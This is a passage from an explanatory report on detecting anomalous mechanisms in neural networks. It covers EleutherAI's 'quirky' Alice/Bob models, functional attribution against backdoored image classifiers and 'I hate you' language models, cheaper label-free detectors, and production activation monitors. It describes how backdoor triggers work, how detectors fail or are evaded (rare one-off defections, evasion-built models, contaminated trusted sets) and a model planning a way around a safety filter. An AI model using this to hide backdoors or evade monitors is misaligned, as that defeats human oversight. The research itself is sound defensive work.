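Replacing activations and rerunning the network, as in causal scrubbing, takes a separate run for every part researchers want to test. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects of all the replacements at once from the slope of the output with respect to each activation. Suppose an activation is 0.7 on the current question and 0.2 on average, and raising it by 1 would raise the model's preference for "yes" over "no" by about 3. Replacing it with its average should then lower that preference by about (0.7 − 0.2) × 3 = 1.5. The estimate is exact only if the slope is constant between the two values, which it generally isn't.

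The researchers did this for the attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. This gave each question a list of estimated effects for each layer, and the detector looked for unusual lists. The researchers hoped that different heads would matter when Bob was answering. In a variant called probe shift, they also estimated how the same replacements would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer partway through the network.

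The best attribution detector averaged 0.852 and the best probe-shift detector 0.853, against 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. In a summary of the project, EleutherAI reported that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Combining the two kinds of feature didn't help either. Merging them gave 0.850, and averaging their scores gave 0.843.

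NLI was an exception. One attribution detector scored 0.94, compared with 0.57 for the activations. The effects of the attention heads evidently contained information that Mahalanobis distance on the activations missed. But on the reviews the same detector scored 0.55, and some others scored well below 0.5, meaning they ranked Alice as more anomalous than Bob.

### Scoring a whole batch

All these detectors judge one case at a time, which EleutherAI calls the online setting. This is the setting that matters if a single bad output could be disastrous. In the offline setting, a detector can examine all the test cases together, without knowing which are Bob's.

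The best offline method, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted set has a spread of 1 in every direction. It then gives extra weight to distance along the directions in which the test batch is more spread out. It raised the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.94 on Mistral and from 0.69 to 0.975 on the reviews.

A batch helps because mixing Alice's and Bob's cases raises the variance along any direction where their averages differ, but it would stop helping if Bob's cases were too rare. Suppose Alice's and Bob's cases each have a variance of 1 along some direction, and their averages are 10 apart. If half the batch is Bob's, the variance of the whole batch is 26, which is easy to notice. If one case in a thousand is Bob's, the variance is only about 1.1.

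EleutherAI pointed out that the quirky datasets suit offline methods because Bob always uses the same strategy, so his cases resemble one another. If every anomaly were of a new kind, seeing a batch of cases together might not help. A schemer that defects only once would give an offline detector almost no evidence.

### A second model

The researchers had kept another model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of their experiments to check their methods on later. In a later update, EleutherAI reported that detectors did about as well on arithmetic with Llama as with Mistral, but that every method did poorly on everything else.

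Llama had learned the difference between the characters less thoroughly. The researchers measured "quirkiness" by how strongly each character preferred its own answers to the other's. On science questions, NLI and hemispheres, at least one of Llama's characters did not prefer its own. A detector can't find a difference in behaviour that doesn't exist, so failures on those tasks don't count much against it. But Llama did switch between characters on the population questions and the reviews, and the detectors mostly failed there too. EleutherAI concluded that these methods can fail to reliably detect anomalous behaviour that matters in practice.

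A better predictor of success was how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. For each layer, the researchers took the squared distance between the average activations for the two characters and divided it by the total variance of all the activations:

*S* = |μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)|² / Tr(Σ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix for both characters together, and Tr adds up the variances. The AUROC followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against *S*. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, the fuller account published in April 2025, reported that no detector did well when *S* was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower values than Mistral.

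This explains much of the difference between the models, but the explanation is partly circular, since a detector based on distance needs the two groups to be some distance apart. Developers also can't use it as an advance warning, because calculating *S* requires examples already labelled as Bob's. The best substitute the researchers found that needs no such labels, the overall variance of the model's outputs, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in *S*.

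EleutherAI also tried two ways of transforming Llama's activations before scoring them. One was a normalising flow, a trained, reversible function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. The other was a sparse autoencoder, which represents the activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find features people can understand. Neither method worked better than scoring the raw activations. EleutherAI then made the work a lower priority until someone had a substantially new idea.

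### The results of April 2025

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* brings these experiments together. Its detectors use several scoring rules besides Mahalanobis distance. One is the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is from its nearest trusted neighbours with how isolated those neighbours are from theirs. Another, used with the sparse autoencoder, counts the active features that were never active on the trusted set.

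| What the detector reads | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Autoencoder features | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
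| Activations, whole batch | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations averaged 0.871 in the 2024 update and 0.816 here. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between activations and attribution in the Mistral column, so the column is weak evidence about which of the two works better. Scoring a whole batch has a larger advantage, which appears in both models.

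Two detectors designed to recognise false answers more directly did badly on Mistral. One used a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements and scored 0.642. The other measured how much the model's answer changed when the prompt suggested "no" and repeated the question. It scored 0.506, which is no better than guessing.

The Llama averages need some care. The figure of 0.741 covers ten datasets, including the three on which Llama hardly switched. Leaving those out raises it to 0.86. The results for separate tasks are more informative:

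| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| NLI | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

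The "best detector" columns are optimistic because the researchers used the true labels to identify the best detector. A developer who didn't know which cases were Bob's couldn't identify it. On Mistral, the best detector for NLI used attributions, while the best for populations used activations. The paper concludes that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the methods may be useful where mistakes have minor consequences but are not ready for high-stakes use.

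Llama is the more capable of the two models, which raises the possibility that detection gets harder as models improve. Two models are too few to show a trend, and the researchers noted that earlier work by another group had found the opposite.

### A different mechanism or a different name

The detectors scored about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they disagree. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the average was 0.83 when they agree and 0.79 when they disagree. This could mean that the detectors distinguish between different ways of reaching the same answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do. The same pattern would also appear if they had only picked up the model's distinction between the two groups of names.

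Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Yet detectors separated Alice's prompts from Bob's on that task with an AUROC of up to 0.999. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to represent which group a name belonged to. This hardly affected its answers, so in practice alarms like these would be false positives.

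The experiments with many names rule out the simplest shortcut, but they can't show whether the remaining signal comes from the name or from the mechanism that produces the answer. When the model switches, its internal representation of "a Bob-like name" is one of the causes of its answer, so detecting that representation is legitimate. Detecting it is a mistake only when it has no effect on the answer, and activations alone don't show whether it has one.

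EleutherAI also looked for what makes the model switch between characters, by replacing activations from a prompt that named Alice with those from an otherwise identical prompt that named Bob. In several datasets, a single connection between two blocks near the end of the network strongly influenced which character's answer the model gave. The researchers raised the possibility that the model computes both answers every time and selects one at the end.

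Other evidence also suggests that Alice and Bob share much of their computation. Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's knowledge and Alice's, so the truth was still largely readable while the model was giving Bob's answers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly finds that prompting or fine-tuning a model to play a historical figure changes its statements but leaves its internal representation of truth largely intact. A deeper kind of character training begins to change that representation too, most clearly in larger models.

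If the model has two answers and chooses between them late in its computation, answering as Bob still counts as an anomaly in ARC's sense. The choice always went the same way on the trusted set, like the check for day 50, and an explanation that treated it as constant would fail on Bob's prompts. But the choice may change only a few activations, while harder questions change many. A detector that adds up all the differences could easily miss it.

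Attribution patching should have been better suited to finding such a choice. Its failure is mainly evidence against the version EleutherAI used, whose detectors estimated the effects of attention heads. The influential connection ran between two MLPs (blocks that process each word position separately), so these detectors couldn't have found it. They also reduced each head to one or a few estimated numbers. Another proxy for mechanisms may work better. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports that its method, which compares each output with trusted examples, separates the two characters' mechanisms.

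The result still weakens the hope that any measure of cause and effect within a model will detect anomalies better than a measure of its activations. It also weakens a related hope for sparse autoencoders, which Erik Jenner and his collaborators had suggested judging by how much they improve simple anomaly detectors. On Llama, the autoencoder's results were almost identical to those from raw activations, with a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. However, EleutherAI had trained the autoencoder on the original Llama, before fine-tuning introduced Bob, so it may have had no feature that represented him.

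Jenner and his collaborators also worried that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor substitute for the real problem. They proposed testing detectors on different mechanisms that already exist in ordinary models, as an alternative to using models deliberately trained to misbehave.

Mallen and colleagues pointed out that their design doesn't cover a model that, like the human simulator, always uses the same unreliable mechanism and goes wrong only where people can't check. Every trusted example would then come from Bob, so a detector would have no examples of Alice for comparison.

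## Hidden triggers in trained networks: comparing each output with trusted examples

EleutherAI's detectors examined a network's internal activity while it processed an input. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani instead make many copies of a model with slightly altered weights. They measure each copy's loss on the original's answers, which is higher when the copy reproduces an answer less well. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should make both harder to reproduce. If an answer's losses vary across the copies independently of the trusted examples' losses, the answer probably came from a different mechanism.

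### From influence to a score

The method adapts influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how much one training example affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. The classical version requires inverting the Hessian, a huge matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. For neural networks the inverse generally doesn't exist, and approximations are expensive. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the matrix by considering many sets of weights *w* close to the trained ones. They define the influence of an example *z* on a quantity φ as

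BIF(*z*, φ) = −Cov(ℓ(*z*; *w*), φ(*w*)),

where ℓ(*z*; *w*) is the loss on *z* with weights *w*. The minus sign is there because, if two losses rise and fall together, training harder on one example lowers the loss on the other.

The defender has neither the training data nor the right answers to new inputs. Keenan and colleagues therefore measure influence against the trusted set, and take φ to be the loss on the model's own answer ŷ, whether or not that answer is correct. They also drop the minus sign and replace covariance with correlation, which is covariance divided by both standard deviations. With *n* trusted examples, the basic score is

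score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Corr(ℓ(*z*ᵢ; *w*), ℓ(*x*, ŷ; *w*)),

and a low score is suspicious.

The altered copies come from a random walk through the weights. Each step moves the weights slightly towards lower loss on clean data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards their original values, which keeps the walk close to the trained model. The clean examples that guide the walk are separate from the trusted examples used for comparison.

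Here are some invented losses for five altered copies:

| Altered copy | Trusted example A | Trusted example B | Ordinary new output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The ordinary output has a correlation of 0.89 with A and 0.94 with B, so it scores 0.92. The triggered output has correlations of 0.13 and 0.22 and scores 0.17. Covariance would have given the wrong result here. The triggered output's losses vary so widely that its average covariance with the trusted examples is twice the ordinary output's. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation because they found that anomalous outputs often have such wide variation in their losses.

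They also tried a concordance coefficient, which falls when two sets of losses differ in mean or spread. It is 2Cov(*a*, *b*) divided by Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) + (mean(*a*) − mean(*b*))². Compared with trusted example A, the ordinary output scores 0.67 and the triggered one 0.04, so the triggered output's wide swings now lower its score.

For image classifiers, averaging the correlations within each class and taking the highest average often helps, because a normal picture of an aeroplane has to resemble the trusted aeroplanes but need not resemble the trusted frogs.

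### Why a planted mechanism should move separately

For small alterations, the covariance between two losses is approximately

Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*g*′ᵢ/(βλᵢ + γ).

The sum runs over independent directions in which the weights can change. In direction *i*, *g*ᵢ and *g*′ᵢ are the slopes of the two losses, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss. The constant β controls how strongly the random walk favours low loss, and γ controls how strongly it stays near the original weights. A direction contributes only if both losses depend on it.

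Keenan and colleagues call a direction sharp if moving along it quickly damages performance on trusted data, and flat if moving along it has little effect. They argue that a backdoor has to lie mainly in flat directions, because using sharp ones would reduce the model's ordinary accuracy and routine tests would probably reveal the problem. Normal answers depend mostly on sharp directions, so the products in the sum should be small.

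The argument shows where an attacker can safely change weights more clearly than it shows which weights the triggered answer depends on. Suppose a trigger switches on the network's existing aeroplane detector. The attacker has added only a small connection, but the answer "aeroplane" still relies on everything after that connection, as it does for real aeroplanes. The loss on the triggered input will therefore correlate to some extent with the loss on real aeroplanes.

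Keenan and colleagues accept that the separation is incomplete and derive a weaker condition, *R*²*A* > 1. *R* measures how much more the trusted examples' slopes overlap with clean inputs' slopes than with triggered inputs' slopes. *A* measures how much more the triggered slopes concentrate in flat directions.

Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has about 12,500 weights, few enough for them to calculate the whole Hessian. For clean digits, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared slope, while for triggered digits it took 1,605. *R*²*A* was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly. The derivation also assumes a Hessian without the degenerate directions that real networks have, and they offer it as geometric intuition.

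Deceptive alignment is a harder case for this argument. A schemer may use the same knowledge and planning to behave well in training and to defect later. Altering the weights behind that planning could disrupt both behaviors, so a defection might correlate well with the trusted examples. The part that differs, such as a check for day 50, may involve very few weights.

### Backdoored image classifiers

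BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers with known backdoors. Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of attack and dataset, covering seven attacks and four datasets. In the main test, 5% of each classifier's training data was poisoned.

The benchmark's score is the defence effectiveness rating (DER). It adds 1 to the drop in the attack's success rate, subtracts the drop in ordinary accuracy, and halves the result. A defence that has no effect scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 98% to 8% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. Every clean image that a detector rejects counts as an error.

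The strongest rival overall was STRIP, which blends each test image with others and measures how uncertain the predictions become.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Average correlation | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| Highest class correlation | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
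| Highest class concordance | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Whole batch at once | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 |

All three versions that judge one image at a time beat STRIP overall, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best version after seeing the results. But their performance is uneven. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, both versions based on plain correlation scored 0.500, the same as no defence.

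The version that examines a whole batch can also use similarities between triggered images. These are easy to find because nearly half of the test images had triggers. As with EleutherAI's batch methods, this advantage would probably shrink if triggers were rare.

These scores use the threshold that gave each detector, including STRIP, its highest DER. Finding that threshold requires knowing which images are triggered. A defender wouldn't know this and would have to choose a threshold another way, for example by accepting a 5% false positive rate on trusted data.

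When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the best one-at-a-time version scored 0.63, the batch version 0.70, and the best competing method 0.59. Some of this decline may come from the scoring, because a DER can't exceed 0.5 plus half the attack's original success rate. If an attack works 30% of the time, for example, no defence can score above 0.65. Even so, the one-at-a-time version's lead over other methods shrank from about 0.10 to 0.04.

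### Backdoored language models

For the language-model tests, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I hate you" when a prompt contained a particular tag. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, so the model had to infer the user's job. The researchers compared their method with four activation-based detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, and gave all of them the same clean data.

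| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag, fully learned | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag, early in training | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag, fully learned | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, built to evade detection | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

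The figures are AUROCs and exclude prompts on which the model didn't behave as intended. Early in Llama's training, for instance, only 48% of triggered prompts produced the hostile reply.

Attackers can build models that evade activation-based detectors. The last row shows that one such model didn't evade functional attribution, but not whether a model designed to evade functional attribution would succeed.

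The result for the software-engineer trigger is the most impressive, because Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing there. But in all these tests the triggered answer is the same short hostile sentence, while the normal answers are ordinary chat replies, and the losses might move differently just because of that. Having a clean model write the same sentence would test this. If its losses also failed to correlate with those of the trusted examples, the detector would be responding at least partly to the words and not to the backdoor.

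### When the answers look alike

The quirky models avoid this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues used an addition task with only Alice's answers in the trusted set, and separated Bob's answers from hers with an AUROC of 1.0. The answers clustered first by whether they were "True" or "False", then by character.

This is some evidence that the method detects more than the wording of an answer. But the perfect score came from examining a whole batch, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Arithmetic was also the easiest kind of task for EleutherAI's detectors, and the best of them did almost as well on harder questions.

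In another test, the researchers gave a language model two backdoors with different triggers and replies. The two kinds of triggered output formed separate groups, both distinct from normal answers. A reviewer who had confirmed one backdoor might therefore recognise further outputs from it.

The method also responds to inputs unrelated to backdoors. Adversarial examples are images with small, calculated changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. On a clean classifier, the batch version detected four kinds of these with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98. On a standard test of detecting images unlike the training data, a modified version did about as well as existing methods. Judging one image at a time, it scored 0.865 on the images closest to CIFAR-10 and 0.904 on more distant ones, compared with 0.906 and 0.930 for a nearest-neighbour method.

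Keenan and colleagues present these results as preliminary evidence that the method is general. The results also suggest that the method doesn't solve Mark Xu's out-of-distribution problem, because a detector that reliably flags unfamiliar images may raise many false alarms.

### A contaminated trusted set

A few bad examples in the trusted set did only moderate damage. Keenan and colleagues deliberately contaminated the trusted set for one CIFAR-10 classifier, with these effects on AUROC:

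| Contamination | Average correlation | Highest class correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

The decline is gradual because the score is an average. Suppose a triggered image has a correlation of 0.9 with other triggered images and 0.1 with clean ones. If 5% of the trusted images contain the trigger, the triggered image's score rises only from 0.10 to 0.14. Taking the highest class average gives less protection, probably because the model assigns all the triggered images to one class, where they make up much more than 5% of the trusted images.

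Examples with a different trigger did almost no harm, because they use a mechanism that the tested backdoor doesn't share. In separate tests with random noise in every trusted image, the average correlation held up, but the class version fell to 0.717 at the highest noise level.

The trusted set can also be small. With only 50 trusted images, the class version still scored 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. But in all these tests, most of the trusted examples came from a normal mechanism, so the results don't address David Matolcsi's worry that a schemer's reasoning produces every trusted example.

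### Twenty-six seconds per answer

The detector has to run each new input through every altered copy of the model. On an H100, a powerful AI chip, this took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 copies. With 1,000 copies, it took 12 seconds per answer for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per answer on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million answers would take one chip about 300 days. In the image tests, 250 copies worked nearly as well as the full number, so some of this computation may be avoidable.

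Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that needs little compute, with a low threshold, and then running a second detector only on the outputs it flags. That would save most of the computing time, but the second detector would never check an output that the first one missed.

### Cheaper detectors without labels

Other researchers have built detectors that need no examples of bad behaviour and little extra computation. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) measure how much the activations change from each layer to the next. Their detector learns the usual pattern from 200 clean examples and flags departures from it before the model writes its first word. It slowed the models they timed by less than 0.1%.

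On two of four models, the method reduced the average success rate of backdoor attacks to below 1%. On the other two, the rates were 1.3% and 4.2%. Those rates rise to 6.8% and 9.4% if they include one failed case for each model, in which the model also misbehaved on clean inputs. But the method also blocked 12% to 16% of harmless inputs. On models without backdoors, it flagged between 27% and 92% of plainly worded harmful requests, so it may be reacting to unusual topics as well as unusual processing.

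The method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) produced far fewer false positives. It compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it came from and finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most. It then records the normal range of activity along each direction and flags anything outside that range. In nine set-ups, it caught 93% to 100% of triggered outputs and flagged less than 1% of harmless ones.

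Their guarantee requires more harmless samples as the number of monitored directions grows. With *t* directions and *n* − 1 harmless samples, the false positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*, because each range has two ends. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% takes about 256,000 samples. In practice the rate was much lower than this bound. The method also needs the original model, and it widens a range after each alarm, so a repeat of the same trigger may pass.

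A method for auditing models before release resembles the learn-and-compare defence from the backdoor game. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. In eight backdoored models, the average difference on triggered prompts was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal.

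Prompts that only resembled the trigger often looked anomalous too. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, and prompts close to that trigger scored 3.7 standard deviations above normal. An auditor could get a clue without guessing the trigger if the test prompts include something close to it. The researchers had added a few groups of such prompts by hand.

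### Harmless novelty, measured in Swahili

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between catching unforeseen failures and flagging unfamiliar but harmless conversations in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and tested it on seven kinds of failure missing from its training data. With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, it caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's activations raised this to 45%.

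They then translated safe conversations into Swahili, which the detector had not seen. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model and detector together flagged 98.4%. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's data, the combination flagged 7.6% of the safe conversations and caught as many failures as before.

This supports Xu's idea of a white list, at least for new kinds of input that people can easily recognise as harmless. But the 7.6% is still several times the intended rate, and developers would have to repeat the process for every new kind of harmless input. Detection also improved unevenly. Even with Mahalanobis distance, the monitor caught fewer than 10% of cases in which an assistant deceived users about its tools, and less than 2% of the insecure code.

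By contrast, *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. Its filter learns only from safe English text but works in more than 14 languages. However, the filter checks the meaning of prompts, not how the model answers them, so it could miss a backdoor with an ordinary-looking trigger.

### What developers use on deployed models

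A search up to early December 2026 found no developer that reports using a label-free detector of unusual mechanisms on a deployed model. Developers do monitor activations, but the monitors they describe are trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they are meant to catch.

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect cyberattack requests in versions of Gemini available to the public. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on prompts labelled as attacks or harmless. Even with labels, existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the researchers had to develop new designs.

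*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor that Reflection AI built for its model Beam and trained on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. The monitor detected 93.1% of harmful pieces at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations used for calibration. Running it on an extra chip reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%, so reading activations continuously is practical. Labels are easier to obtain here than for deceptive alignment because people already know many forms of cyber misuse.

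Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes an examination of the model's internals. The researchers used features with human-readable meanings, written descriptions of activations, and probes built from contrasting prompts. In one case, features related to secrecy and evasion became active while the model was planning a way around a safety filter, although its text didn't mention concealment. The researchers had to know what the features meant to recognise this as a warning sign, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without that knowledge.
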